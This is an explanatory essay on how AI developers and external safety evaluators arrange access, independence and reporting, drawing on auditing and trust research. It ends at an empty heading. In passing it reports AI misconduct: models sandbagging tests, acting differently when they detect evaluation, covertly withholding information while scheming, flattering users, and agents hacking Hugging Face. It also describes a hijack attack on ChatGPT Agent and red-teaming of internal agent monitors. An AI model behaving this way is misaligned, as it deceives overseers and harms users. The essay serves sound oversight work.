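# Structuring working relationships between AI developers and external safety evaluators

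## Who evaluates AI developers from outside, and on what terms

In an external evaluation, someone outside an AI company examines its models, safeguards or internal practices. The developer is the company that trains the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the external evaluator is the outside organisation or individual researcher. Developers also test their own models, but external evaluators add specialist knowledge and ways of probing a model that its makers did not think of, and they usually have less of a stake in a reassuring result.

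The terms of this work are mostly unsettled. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators said their field has no standards for how they work with developers or for what their reports must contain. Each evaluator therefore negotiates terms with each developer. An evaluator who works in the developer's office, with access to its systems and friends on its staff, will probably find more problems than an outsider who gets a week with the model. But that evaluator also has more to lose by publishing findings that reflect badly on those friends.

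### The evaluators

Nonprofits do much of the best-known outside evaluation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, especially agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Redwood Research works on the danger that people lose control of AI systems, and Palisade Research studies AI capabilities.

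Commercial firms have also entered the field. The consulting company Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited assessments of AI. Desai (2026) discloses in *Schellman CEO* that the firm's chief executive is an interested party in the debate over who should do the auditing.

The main government evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. The US center leads evaluations of unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI under a May 2026 agreement, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

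### Kinds of work

External evaluators' most familiar job is testing a model before its release. They give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure capabilities such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. If the tests reveal a problem, the developer can add safeguards, postpone the release or disclose the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers worked with early versions of GPT-5. Those testing biology and cybersecurity tried the model with and without its safety measures, to see its underlying capability. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces on the way to an answer. That text can expose sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test.

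External evaluators often have little time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model but says it got four, after it had already reduced the scope. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. Four days may be enough to show that a model gives dangerous help, but finding none in that time is weak evidence that it can't. Longer tests also have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the test settings, and evaluators worry that models increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them.

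An evaluator reviewing a developer's own risk report checks the reasoning and evidence behind the developer's case that the risk is low, much as a referee checks a scientific paper. In October 2025, METR published a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of sabotage, and METR agreed with that conclusion. It relied partly on internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees, none of which were public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February 2026 report, lists among its evidence five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Evaluators learn a good deal this way, but mostly from material the developer has selected or written.

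An evaluator can investigate an incident after it happens, as METR did when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The evaluator then tries to reconstruct what the agents did and why, whereas a release test can only estimate what a model might do.

An audit of practices examines the company rather than the model, checking whether its safeguards work and whether its staff follow the procedures it has announced. In 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. METR calls this red-teaming, which means attacking a system to expose its flaws. The exercise covered only one of the many safeguards that a full audit would cover.

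Embedded evaluation places the evaluator's staff inside the developer, with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Six METR employees have worked at Anthropic on these terms since October 2026. Embedded staff could do any of the other jobs, but they can notice more without having to ask for information.

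METR's work includes an example of every kind. The field is small, and an evaluator that reviews a developer's report this month may well want early access to that developer's next model.

### The parts of a relationship

Whatever the job, the two sides have seven things to settle: selection, payment, scope, access, staff contact, publication and follow-up.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside evaluators, which experts cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* regard as a threat to independence. Developers, donors or governments can pay for evaluations. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline. The company says that no payment depends on the results.

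Scope is the question the evaluator has to answer, and it can be narrow. For example, SecureBio's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Access is the set of models, documents and systems the evaluator may use to answer that question. Contact with staff needs its own terms, because employees know things that aren't written down and may speak less freely with a manager in the room. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private interviews with their staff.

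Publication terms determine what the public can read, when, and who makes the final decision. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. Follow-up is what the developer does with the findings. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained a copy for harmful uses to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Few organisations outside the large developers could repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method instead. OpenAI changed the experiment on their advice and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

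Developers have more leverage than outside evaluators in most of these arrangements, because an evaluator who rejects a developer's terms has no unreleased model to test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

### Independence and two kinds of trust

Independence is freedom from ties that could bias an evaluator's judgement. Money and shares are the obvious ties, but career hopes, friendships and the need for future access can also bias judgement, though less visibly.

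Anthropic requires four things of evaluators: independence, expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that independence here means holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. More than 100 AI researchers set out a similar minimum for independence in a public letter of 18 September 2026. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted embedded evaluators that are not owned or governed by frontier developers, have no other significant business with them, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

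Accenture is hard to classify under either definition. On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that it would fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, but said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, which is plainly a tie, though the letter leaves open whether it counts as "significant" business.

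METR more easily meets the financial criteria because it takes no payment from AI companies. But it disclosed in one report that working with unreleased models and using the companies' computing power for free incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Neither Anthropic's definition, as reported, nor the letter's minimum list mentions an evaluator's wish to keep its access.

Trust, unlike independence, is a belief that one party holds about another. It takes two forms, and either can exist without the other. Competence trust is the belief that the other party can do what it says. A developer that shares secrets needs to believe that the evaluator can protect them, so METR had reason to publish its August 2026 account of two security incidents of its own. METR believes attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. Goodwill trust is the belief that the other party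 means well and will not exploit one's weaknesses. An evaluator who accepts a developer's written answers without seeing the underlying records is relying on goodwill trust.

A developer can have both kinds of trust in an evaluator that is not independent, such as a consultancy it has employed for years. That trust may make the work run smoothly, but it gives an outside reader no reason to believe the evaluator's report.

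### From GPT-4 to employee-like access

Around the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, which tested them for dangerous capabilities. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks). It also did not have the version that OpenAI finally released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. The team also did early work with Anthropic's Claude. In December 2023 it became a separate organisation called METR.

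METR later said that these tests were informal pilots or research collaborations, not the audits that many people had taken them for. Non-disclosure agreements covered everything, so METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally committed to letting the results affect a release, and METR lacked the access that a proper evaluation would have needed. The difference from an audit still matters when reading system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, because an evaluator's name there shows that some outside testing took place but not what the testers could see or say.

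Government testing became formal in 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of today's American centre, signed agreements with both companies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. Through 2025, much outside evaluation still consisted of short tests just before a launch. METR argued in January of that year that such testing was inadequate for managing the risk, because a model can be dangerous inside the company before any release. METR's own work had begun to move further inside developers before anyone pledged employee-like access. Its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report came in October 2025, and in March 2026 it published the results of three weeks that a staff member had spent attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

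The pledges came after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July and other incidents came to light over the summer. On 9 September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to having evaluators work inside the company permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised "independent evaluators with employee-like access" too, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

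These were statements of intent. Anthropic named Accenture as a partner on 18 September, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged then that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The agreements that followed in October and November differed considerably in the rights they gave evaluators.

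### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, which roughly means whether the models behave as intended. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is also to assess them. An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems they report.

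The commitment on outside evaluation is narrow. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause, under which the outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system runs as designed without assessing whether the design is good enough or how dangerous the model is. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them.

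The accord also has no legal force. It imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, and it contains no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Developers may choose any auditor, with no government licence required. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts that freedom as a strength because it avoids the usual problems of state licensing, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish a company for breaking a public promise. That would make the accord partly enforceable, but only against companies that break their promises, and a company that hires an undemanding auditor has arguably kept its promise.

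The accord originally had no dates. In early December the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

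## How high-stakes evaluation differs from ordinary collaboration

The companies that signed the accord now have to bring in outsiders. A developer and an outside organisation first need to decide whether they are collaborating or whether one is judging the other. This decision is easy to skip because the same people may do both jobs, with the same access and much the same tests. But it affects nearly every later term of their agreement, including who picks the staff and who approves the final text.

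To tell an evaluation from a collaboration, it is more useful to ask who will act on a reassuring result than to go by the arrangement's name. The partners are collaborating if only they will act on it, but if a customer, a regulator or a board will too, the work is an evaluation and needs an evaluation's terms. Names don't settle the question. In August 2025, OpenAI called one set of tests both a "joint evaluation" and an "external evaluation" (OpenAI, 2025). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the past assessments of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as "Partnership", although METR took no payment for them.

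### Four differences

OpenAI's 2025 project with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is a clear example of joint work. The two organisations studied scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. They built tests for it and then trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions, such as withholding information that mattered to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

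The collaboration mainly benefited the partners, since OpenAI got a training method and Apollo got a research result. An evaluation mostly benefits people outside the two organizations. The developer has its own tests, but it can't give outsiders much reason to believe them. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) points out that financial auditors state this purpose in every report they sign: an audit exists to give confidence that a company's accounts are fair.

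Failure is also harder to detect in high-stakes evaluation than in ordinary collaboration. If the anti-scheming training had not worked, the 13% figure would have barely changed and the researchers would have seen it, though OpenAI warned that the models might have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. But an evaluator who misses a problem writes the same report as one who examined a sound model, so readers learn of the mistake only if the problem later causes harm or someone else finds it.

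In their collaboration, OpenAI and Apollo both wanted the rate of covert actions to go down. A developer under evaluation, by contrast, wants a good report, ideally before the launch date, while the reader wants an accurate one. These goals conflict only when the model is unsound, which is the case people commission evaluations to catch.

Finally, either partner in a joint project can leave, and both lose something if that happens. In most evaluations, the developer would lose little by ending the relationship or not renewing it, and the people who rely on the report have no say in that decision.

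### Finding a problem and reporting it

Accounting researchers have studied this situation for decades, because a company also chooses and pays the auditor whose report its investors rely on. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it.

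The definition applies to AI using two probabilities. The discovery probability, d, is the chance that an evaluator finds a serious problem if one exists. The reporting probability, r, is the chance that an evaluator who has found the problem tells those who rely on the evaluation. Quality is d × r, using the true probabilities, not the market's estimates of them. Because the two are multiplied, a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other.

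Doxey and colleagues say there is still little agreement on how to define audit quality, and propose a definition based on whether the auditor's opinion is accurate. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) cites survey evidence suggesting that individual investors look for competence, whereas audit professionals look for compliance with auditing standards. Compliance is the easiest of these to check, but an AI evaluator could follow every agreed step and still have a low d if the steps were weak. DeAngelo's definition is the most useful for designing a relationship because it separates two things that closeness may push in opposite directions.

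Auditors seem to fail on both counts. Rajgopal and colleagues collected the faults alleged in 141 enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and 153 lawsuits. The most common allegation, in 200 cases, was that the auditor had not gathered enough good evidence, which is mainly a failure of discovery. Lack of independence from the client was alleged in 122. Most of these cases settled, so the figures reflect allegations rather than court findings.

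DeAngelo also explained how a client's freedom to leave could lower r, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the steps. An auditor learns a client's business in the first year, which makes later audits cheaper. Competing firms therefore bid below cost for the first year and expect to recover the loss later. Once a firm has taken that loss, the client can threaten to switch auditors. But an auditor caught covering for one client may lose the rest, so DeAngelo expected large firms with many clients to be more independent.

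Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown the learning effect to be significant. For AI evaluators it probably is, since learning a developer's code, tools and staff takes time, and the future reward at stake may be access instead of fees. DeAngelo's counterweight looks weaker in AI because there are too few leading developers for an evaluator to spread its risk over hundreds of clients. More of the counterweight has to come from the evaluator's reputation with donors, governments and other researchers.

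### What a clean report is worth

A reader who sees a clean report wants to know how likely it is that a serious problem exists anyway. Let p be the chance of such a problem before the evaluation. There are two ways to get a clean report. In one, the problem exists and the evaluator fails either to find it or to report it, which has probability p(1 − dr). In the other, there is no problem, which has probability 1 − p. If evaluators never raise false alarms, every sound model gets a clean report. The chance of a problem after a clean report is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

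p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 0.2, so that 200 of every 1,000 models have a serious problem. The table compares three hypothetical evaluators. All values are illustrative.

| Evaluator | d | r | Problems found, of 200 | Problems reported | Clean reports | Clean reports that hide a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 0.4 | 0.95 | 80 | 76 | 924 | 124 (13%) |
| Close, reluctant to report | 0.8 | 0.5 | 160 | 80 | 920 | 120 (13%) |
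| Close, free to report | 0.8 | 0.95 | 160 | 152 | 848 | 48 (6%) |

A clean report from either the distant evaluator or the close but reluctant one cuts the chance of a problem only from 20% to about 13%, but for quite different reasons. The distant evaluator had failed to find the problem in 120 of its 124 misleading reports, while the reluctant one knew about the problem in 80 of its 120. More access would help the distant evaluator a great deal, but the reluctant one mainly needs protection when it publishes bad news.

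The example also gives a rough limit on how much reluctance a reader should tolerate. Moving the evaluator inside doubles d, from 0.4 to 0.8, so the reader still gains as long as r stays above 0.475, half its original value. Much better access would therefore outweigh a modest loss of candour, but not a large one.

Simunic and Stein used the same formula for financial audits, with a single number for the power of the auditor's tests in place of d × r. If the prior chance of error is 0.2 and the tests catch 90% of errors, a clean opinion leaves a 2% chance of a hidden error. They left out false alarms because they assumed that an auditor who sees signs of an error keeps checking until it is clear whether there is one. They also thought honest reporting would vary little between firms, because an auditor who hides a known error commits fraud and risks going to prison and losing their licence.

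That last assumption is hard to transfer to AI. The accord requires no licence, so an AI evaluator may have none to lose. Simunic and Stein also acknowledged that reporting becomes a real issue when the criteria for an error are ambiguous, and in AI they usually are. Without lying, an evaluator under pressure can decide that a worrying result was an artefact of the test, or describe a serious finding as minor. I expect a low r to look like a series of defensible judgement calls.

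The formula treats a problem as either serious or absent, while real reports include graded findings and a statement of limits. It also ignores false alarms, which would make a clean report slightly less reassuring because fewer sound models would receive one. If 10% of sound models got a false alarm, the distant evaluator's 13% would rise to about 15%. Expecting an evaluation may also lower p, since a developer has less to gain from cutting corners if someone will probably notice. Readers can't observe d or r, so they have to infer them from the evaluator's reputation and whatever it discloses about its access.

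The most important omission is that the developer may fix problems it learns about privately. Suppose the reluctant evaluator tells the developer about the 80 problems it keeps from the public, and the developer fixes them all. Then only 40 of the 920 clean reports, or about 4%, would be wrong. This is the best argument for close, friendly work, but it depends on the developer making the repairs, which the reader has no way to check.

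### Classifying real arrangements

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the other's tests would work. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's findings that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, and that every model from either company except o3 had some tendency to flatter users. OpenAI found that Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, and that they resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training) less well than o3 and o4-mini.

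When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, the work was mainly joint research. Anthropic improved its testing tools, OpenAI saw how its models behaved in unfamiliar scenarios, and no release depended on the results because the models were already public. Both companies had a commercial reason to find fault with their rival's models, but also a reason to go easy on them, because the rival was testing theirs at the same time. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

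Outsiders can still learn from the faults each company found, since those come with evidence, but they can learn less from the absence of other faults. Anthropic could not use tests that needed the models' private reasoning text, and it left out OpenAI's o3-pro because Anthropic's tools didn't work with that model. Bowman and colleagues were reassured partly by the time the models had already spent in public use.

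OpenAI's security work with the UK and US government institutes is harder to classify as either high-stakes evaluation or ordinary collaboration. From May 2025, the UK institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning text of its monitoring models. The teams met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the institute attacked the safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them.

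The US centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its experts at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

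The UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI went well as a collaboration to find and close security holes, because both sides wanted them closed. But the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* sets out two purposes, to help developers strengthen their systems and to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks. The second purpose is evaluation. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. That opinion is informed, but it comes from a team that had spent months helping to strengthen them. A government that wanted to know whether the safeguards were strong enough would do well to also ask an evaluator who had not worked on them.

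The American centre has had two roles from the start. Under the 2024 agreements, NIST planned to evaluate the companies' models and suggest safety improvements.

Goodfire has the title of evaluator at OpenAI, but its work there is collaboration. Goodfire builds interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presented it as one of four organisations that would independently evaluate the company's models and safeguards. Goodfire describes its job as to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. By contrast, Transluce's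 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent insights to both the company and the public.

The blogger thezvi welcomed the extra help but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to independently assess a company that might buy it.

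The work is still just as valuable to OpenAI, but the company's public use of it is a problem. OpenAI said the programme would give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that the company linked the programme to its promise of independent assessment under the White House accord, but help with debugging shouldn't count towards that promise.

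### Should one organisation do both?

The practical case for mixing the roles is strong. Few people can do this work, and those who have helped build a safeguard often know best where it might break. OpenAI argues that continuing collaborations go deeper than one-off tests before a release. It has an interest in saying so, but the UK institute's results support the claim. With inside access, the institute's team found failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find.

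Accountants have had the same debate about firms that sell consulting to the companies they audit. Arruñada (1999) argued in *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors* that combining the two lowers total costs, makes auditors more competent, and doesn't necessarily damage their independence. He wanted regulators to let the market determine the best mix of services and safeguards.

Markets can discipline auditors because investors can respond to accounts they distrust. Simunic and Stein explain that these investors offer less for the company's shares, which gives honest managers a reason to pay for a credible audit. People whom an AI model might harm often have no dealings with its developer, so they can't put similar financial pressure on it. Arruñada's argument is therefore weaker for AI than for company accounts.

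There is also some evidence against mixing auditing with other services. Rajgopal and colleagues found that auditors who earned a larger share of their fees from auditing faced fewer allegations in five of the six most common categories. That is only a correlation, and those auditors may have put more effort into the audit. Closeness to a client can affect judgement even without a consulting fee. In an experiment with 144 German auditors that Newswise reported, those with more affinity for the client proposed smaller corrections.

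An evaluator that has helped design something may end up assessing its own work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's new assessment of OpenAI builds on the two organizations' earlier joint research. One question in the assessment is whether training encourages models to undermine human control. Apollo's experience makes it a good choice to investigate this, but if OpenAI now uses the anti-scheming method they developed together, Apollo will be judging a technique whose success it has a stake in.

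Simunic and Stein identify three things that managers may value in an audit firm: control, which helps them run the company; credibility, which gives outsiders a reason to believe the accounts; and the range of other services the firm sells. Managers and investors want much the same from control and from the other services, but their interests conflict over credibility. The same work tends to produce both control and credibility, so a complete ban on mixing the two would waste a lot of useful knowledge.

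A reasonable compromise is to let an organisation both help a developer and evaluate it, but not on the same safeguard. Where the field is too small for that, staff who did not help the developer should write the public assessment and disclose what their colleagues helped to build. The two sides need to agree on this before the work starts, because once a collaborative debugging project has produced a reassuring result, the developer will be tempted to publish it as an independent one.

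## What trust, past dealings and shared goals do for cooperation between organisations

Even an evaluator that has never helped to build a safeguard needs the developer's cooperation, because its staff have to get accounts, documents and honest answers from people who have other work to do. Management scholars have studied for decades why some organisations cooperate more readily than others, mostly by looking at manufacturers and their suppliers or companies in alliances. Their findings are mainly relevant to d, the chance that an evaluator finds a serious problem, because cooperation brings out information. They are much less relevant to r, the chance that the evaluator reports what it found. A carmaker that finds a fault in a supplier's part, for instance, can send the part back and usually has no outside reader to report to.

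### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something important for it, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Their paper is theoretical and is about individuals at work, but later surveys of whole organisations use its terms.

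On this definition, people can cooperate without trusting each other. They may fear punishment by someone more powerful, or their interests may happen to coincide. A developer that opened its systems to an evaluator only to avoid a regulator's fine would be cooperating, and the evaluator could still learn a lot.

Mayer and colleagues list three qualities that make a party trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting party, aside from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles the trusting party finds acceptable. Ability corresponds to competence trust, while benevolence and integrity are parts of goodwill trust.

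Whether a partner has benevolence or integrity matters in evaluation, though it may not matter much in ordinary business. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee deciding whether to tell a manager about a mistake. A manager who is benevolent towards the employee may try to shield them, while a less benevolent one may use the information to help the company, even at the employee's expense. Most people would rather confess to the benevolent manager. If the employee is a developer and the manager an evaluator, benevolence raises d, because the developer's staff confide more, but it may lower r, because the evaluator wants to protect them. Integrity could raise both, as long as the evaluator's principles include telling readers what it found and the developer accepts this from the start.

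Mayer and colleagues also proposed, but didn't test, that integrity matters most early on, when the parties have had little direct contact, and that benevolence matters more as they get to know each other. If they are right, a developer's trust in a long-serving evaluator will depend increasingly on expecting the evaluator to be kind.

The evaluator's trust in the developer also affects r. According to the paper, a boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is perfectly predictable, but that predictability doesn't encourage them to bring it. An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model is in a similar position, and will report more freely if it believes the developer won't retaliate.

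### How trust brings out information

The best evidence that trust affects cooperation between organisations comes from the car industry. *The Economic Value of Trust in Supplier-Buyer Relationships* covers 453 relationships between suppliers and carmakers in the United States, Japan and Korea. Suppliers that trusted a carmaker shared more information with it, and the two sides spent less on negotiating and settling disputes. The least trusted carmaker spent twice the share of its face-to-face time with suppliers on contracts and haggling that the most trusted one did.

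Evaluators have little time for haggling. A day spent arguing about accounts or permissions would have used up a quarter of SecureBio's time with OpenAI's Astra model.

Trust based on incentives may be enough to get organisations to share information. *Calculative trust, relational trust, and organizational performance*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, separates trust that comes from weighing up the partner's incentives from trust that comes from social ties. Both kinds improved performance, but calculative trust did so partly by increasing the exchange of information. A developer might therefore share a good deal with an evaluator it doesn't particularly like, if it expects the evaluator to protect its trade secrets and thinks that hiding things would harm it more than disclosing them. This would raise d without the friendships that put r at risk.

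Zaheer and Harris (2006), in *Interorganizational Trust*, reviewed the research on trust between organisations, including a 1992 study by Moorman, Zaltman and Deshpandé. In that study, trust improved the quality of the partners' interactions and their commitment to each other, but the researchers could not show that it made anyone use more of the information they received. An evaluator who receives a lot of information from a friendly developer still has to read it sceptically.

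A supplier that explains its production problems may get help with them, but a developer that hands over a failed safety test may get a bad report. Trust would therefore probably produce less candour in an evaluation than the car study suggests.

### Past dealings

If trust leads organisations to share more information, developers have a reason to hire evaluators they already know. *Does Familiarity Breed Trust* (Gulati, 1995) is the classic study of repeat partnerships, based on alliances that companies in several industries formed between 1970 and 1989. Some partners protect themselves by sharing ownership, which ties their interests together, while others rely on a looser agreement. Companies that had allied with each other before were less likely to share ownership, and so were partners from the same country. Gulati concluded that familiarity had led the partners to trust each other.

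But the study did not measure trust. Zaheer and Harris note that Gulati assumed it existed wherever companies had formed repeated alliances. The partners might equally have learned that shared ownership was not worth the trouble.

Researchers who asked companies directly about trust got weaker results. In Zaheer and Harris's review, Young-Ybarra and Wiersema (1999) found no sign that companies with earlier dealings or longer relationships trusted each other more, and Lui and Ngo (2004) found only a mild correlation between earlier dealings and trust. Ganesan (1994) could not show that either the amount of past contact or satisfaction with it built trust. Moorman, Deshpandé and Zaltman (1993) found that expertise, sincerity, integrity, tact, timeliness and confidentiality increased trust, while congeniality reduced it.

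Vanneste, Puranam and Kretschmer (2014), in *Trust over Time in Exchange Relationships*, combined 39 studies and found that trust does rise with the length of a relationship, but only slightly on average. The results varied so much between studies that other factors must be at work, and the paper proposes four:

- Partners correct their first impressions, which can move trust up or down.
- The relationship becomes more or less valuable to them.
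- They come to identify with each other.
- Relationships with little trust end early, so the old ones that remain look more trusting than they would otherwise.

The last mechanism, selection, should worry readers of evaluations. Suppose a developer works with five evaluators and stops inviting back the two that published the harshest reports. After some years it will have long and trusting relationships with the other three, even though nobody has become friendlier. A long relationship is then partly a sign of a low r, and a survey of trust among the remaining evaluators would not reveal this.

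Two further studies suggest that trust doesn't grow in a straight line. In *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, Gulati and Sytch (2008) surveyed component buyers at Ford and Chrysler. Excluding incomplete answers and parts made in-house left 143 observations on 109 suppliers. This time they measured trust, using six questions on a seven-point scale. A shared history built trust, but only after an early period of ambivalence. *Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, a meta-analysis of 168 tests, found that trust first rises with the length of a relationship and later falls. The two results are compatible if trust starts slowly, climbs and eventually declines, but neither study gives a number of years that a developer and an evaluator could use.

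Past dealings probably raise d more through knowledge than through trust. On a second visit, the evaluator knows which records exist and whom to ask. But partners who know each other also take fewer precautions, as Gulati originally found, and this puts both probabilities at risk. Between two manufacturers, fewer precautions save legal fees. An evaluator that stops asking for raw logs lowers its own d, and one that no longer insists on a written right to publish endangers r.

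### Trust between people and trust between organisations

A developer can trust an evaluating organisation even if their staff are not friends. Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998), in *Does Trust Matter?*, studied trust between organisations and trust between the individuals who handled the relationship, using 107 pairs of buyers and suppliers in the electrical equipment industry. The two kinds of trust were closely related but distinct, and they played different roles. Organisational trust was associated with better performance, measured by how well the relationship met its goals. The data did not support the idea that personal trust reduces conflict between the companies.

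The two forms of trust also seem to come from different sources. According to Zaheer and Harris's review, Hagen and Simons (2003) found that fair personal treatment led to trust between people, whereas fair procedures led to trust between organisations. They also found that trust between organisations was associated with higher performance, while the results for trust between people were mixed.

These findings are encouraging for evaluation because the kind of trust that appears to help most is also easier to reconcile with independence. A developer can earn it by giving every evaluator the same access on the same schedule, and an evaluator can earn it by following its published rules on handling secrets. This trust should help d with little harm to r, and it can last after a friendly contact leaves. Neither study measured r, so the expected effect on r is an inference.

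Friendships do more to keep a relationship going. Seabright and colleagues (1992), also in the review, found that partners tend to part when they no longer suit each other's needs, but that attachments between the people in contact make a break less likely. Such attachments could keep an evaluator in place after its skills have fallen behind the newest models, and its d would decline while everyone involved remained satisfied.

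Sharing an office is the main feature of embedded evaluation. Carson and colleagues (2003) found that clients and suppliers who worked in the same place relied more on trust to govern their projects. Projects that relied more on trust tended to perform better, but working in the same place did not make trust more effective. This suggests that embedding an evaluator will lead people to rely more on trust, whether or not it has proved useful. Any gain in d is more likely to come from what the evaluator can observe on site than from greater trust.

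### Do contracts crowd out trust?

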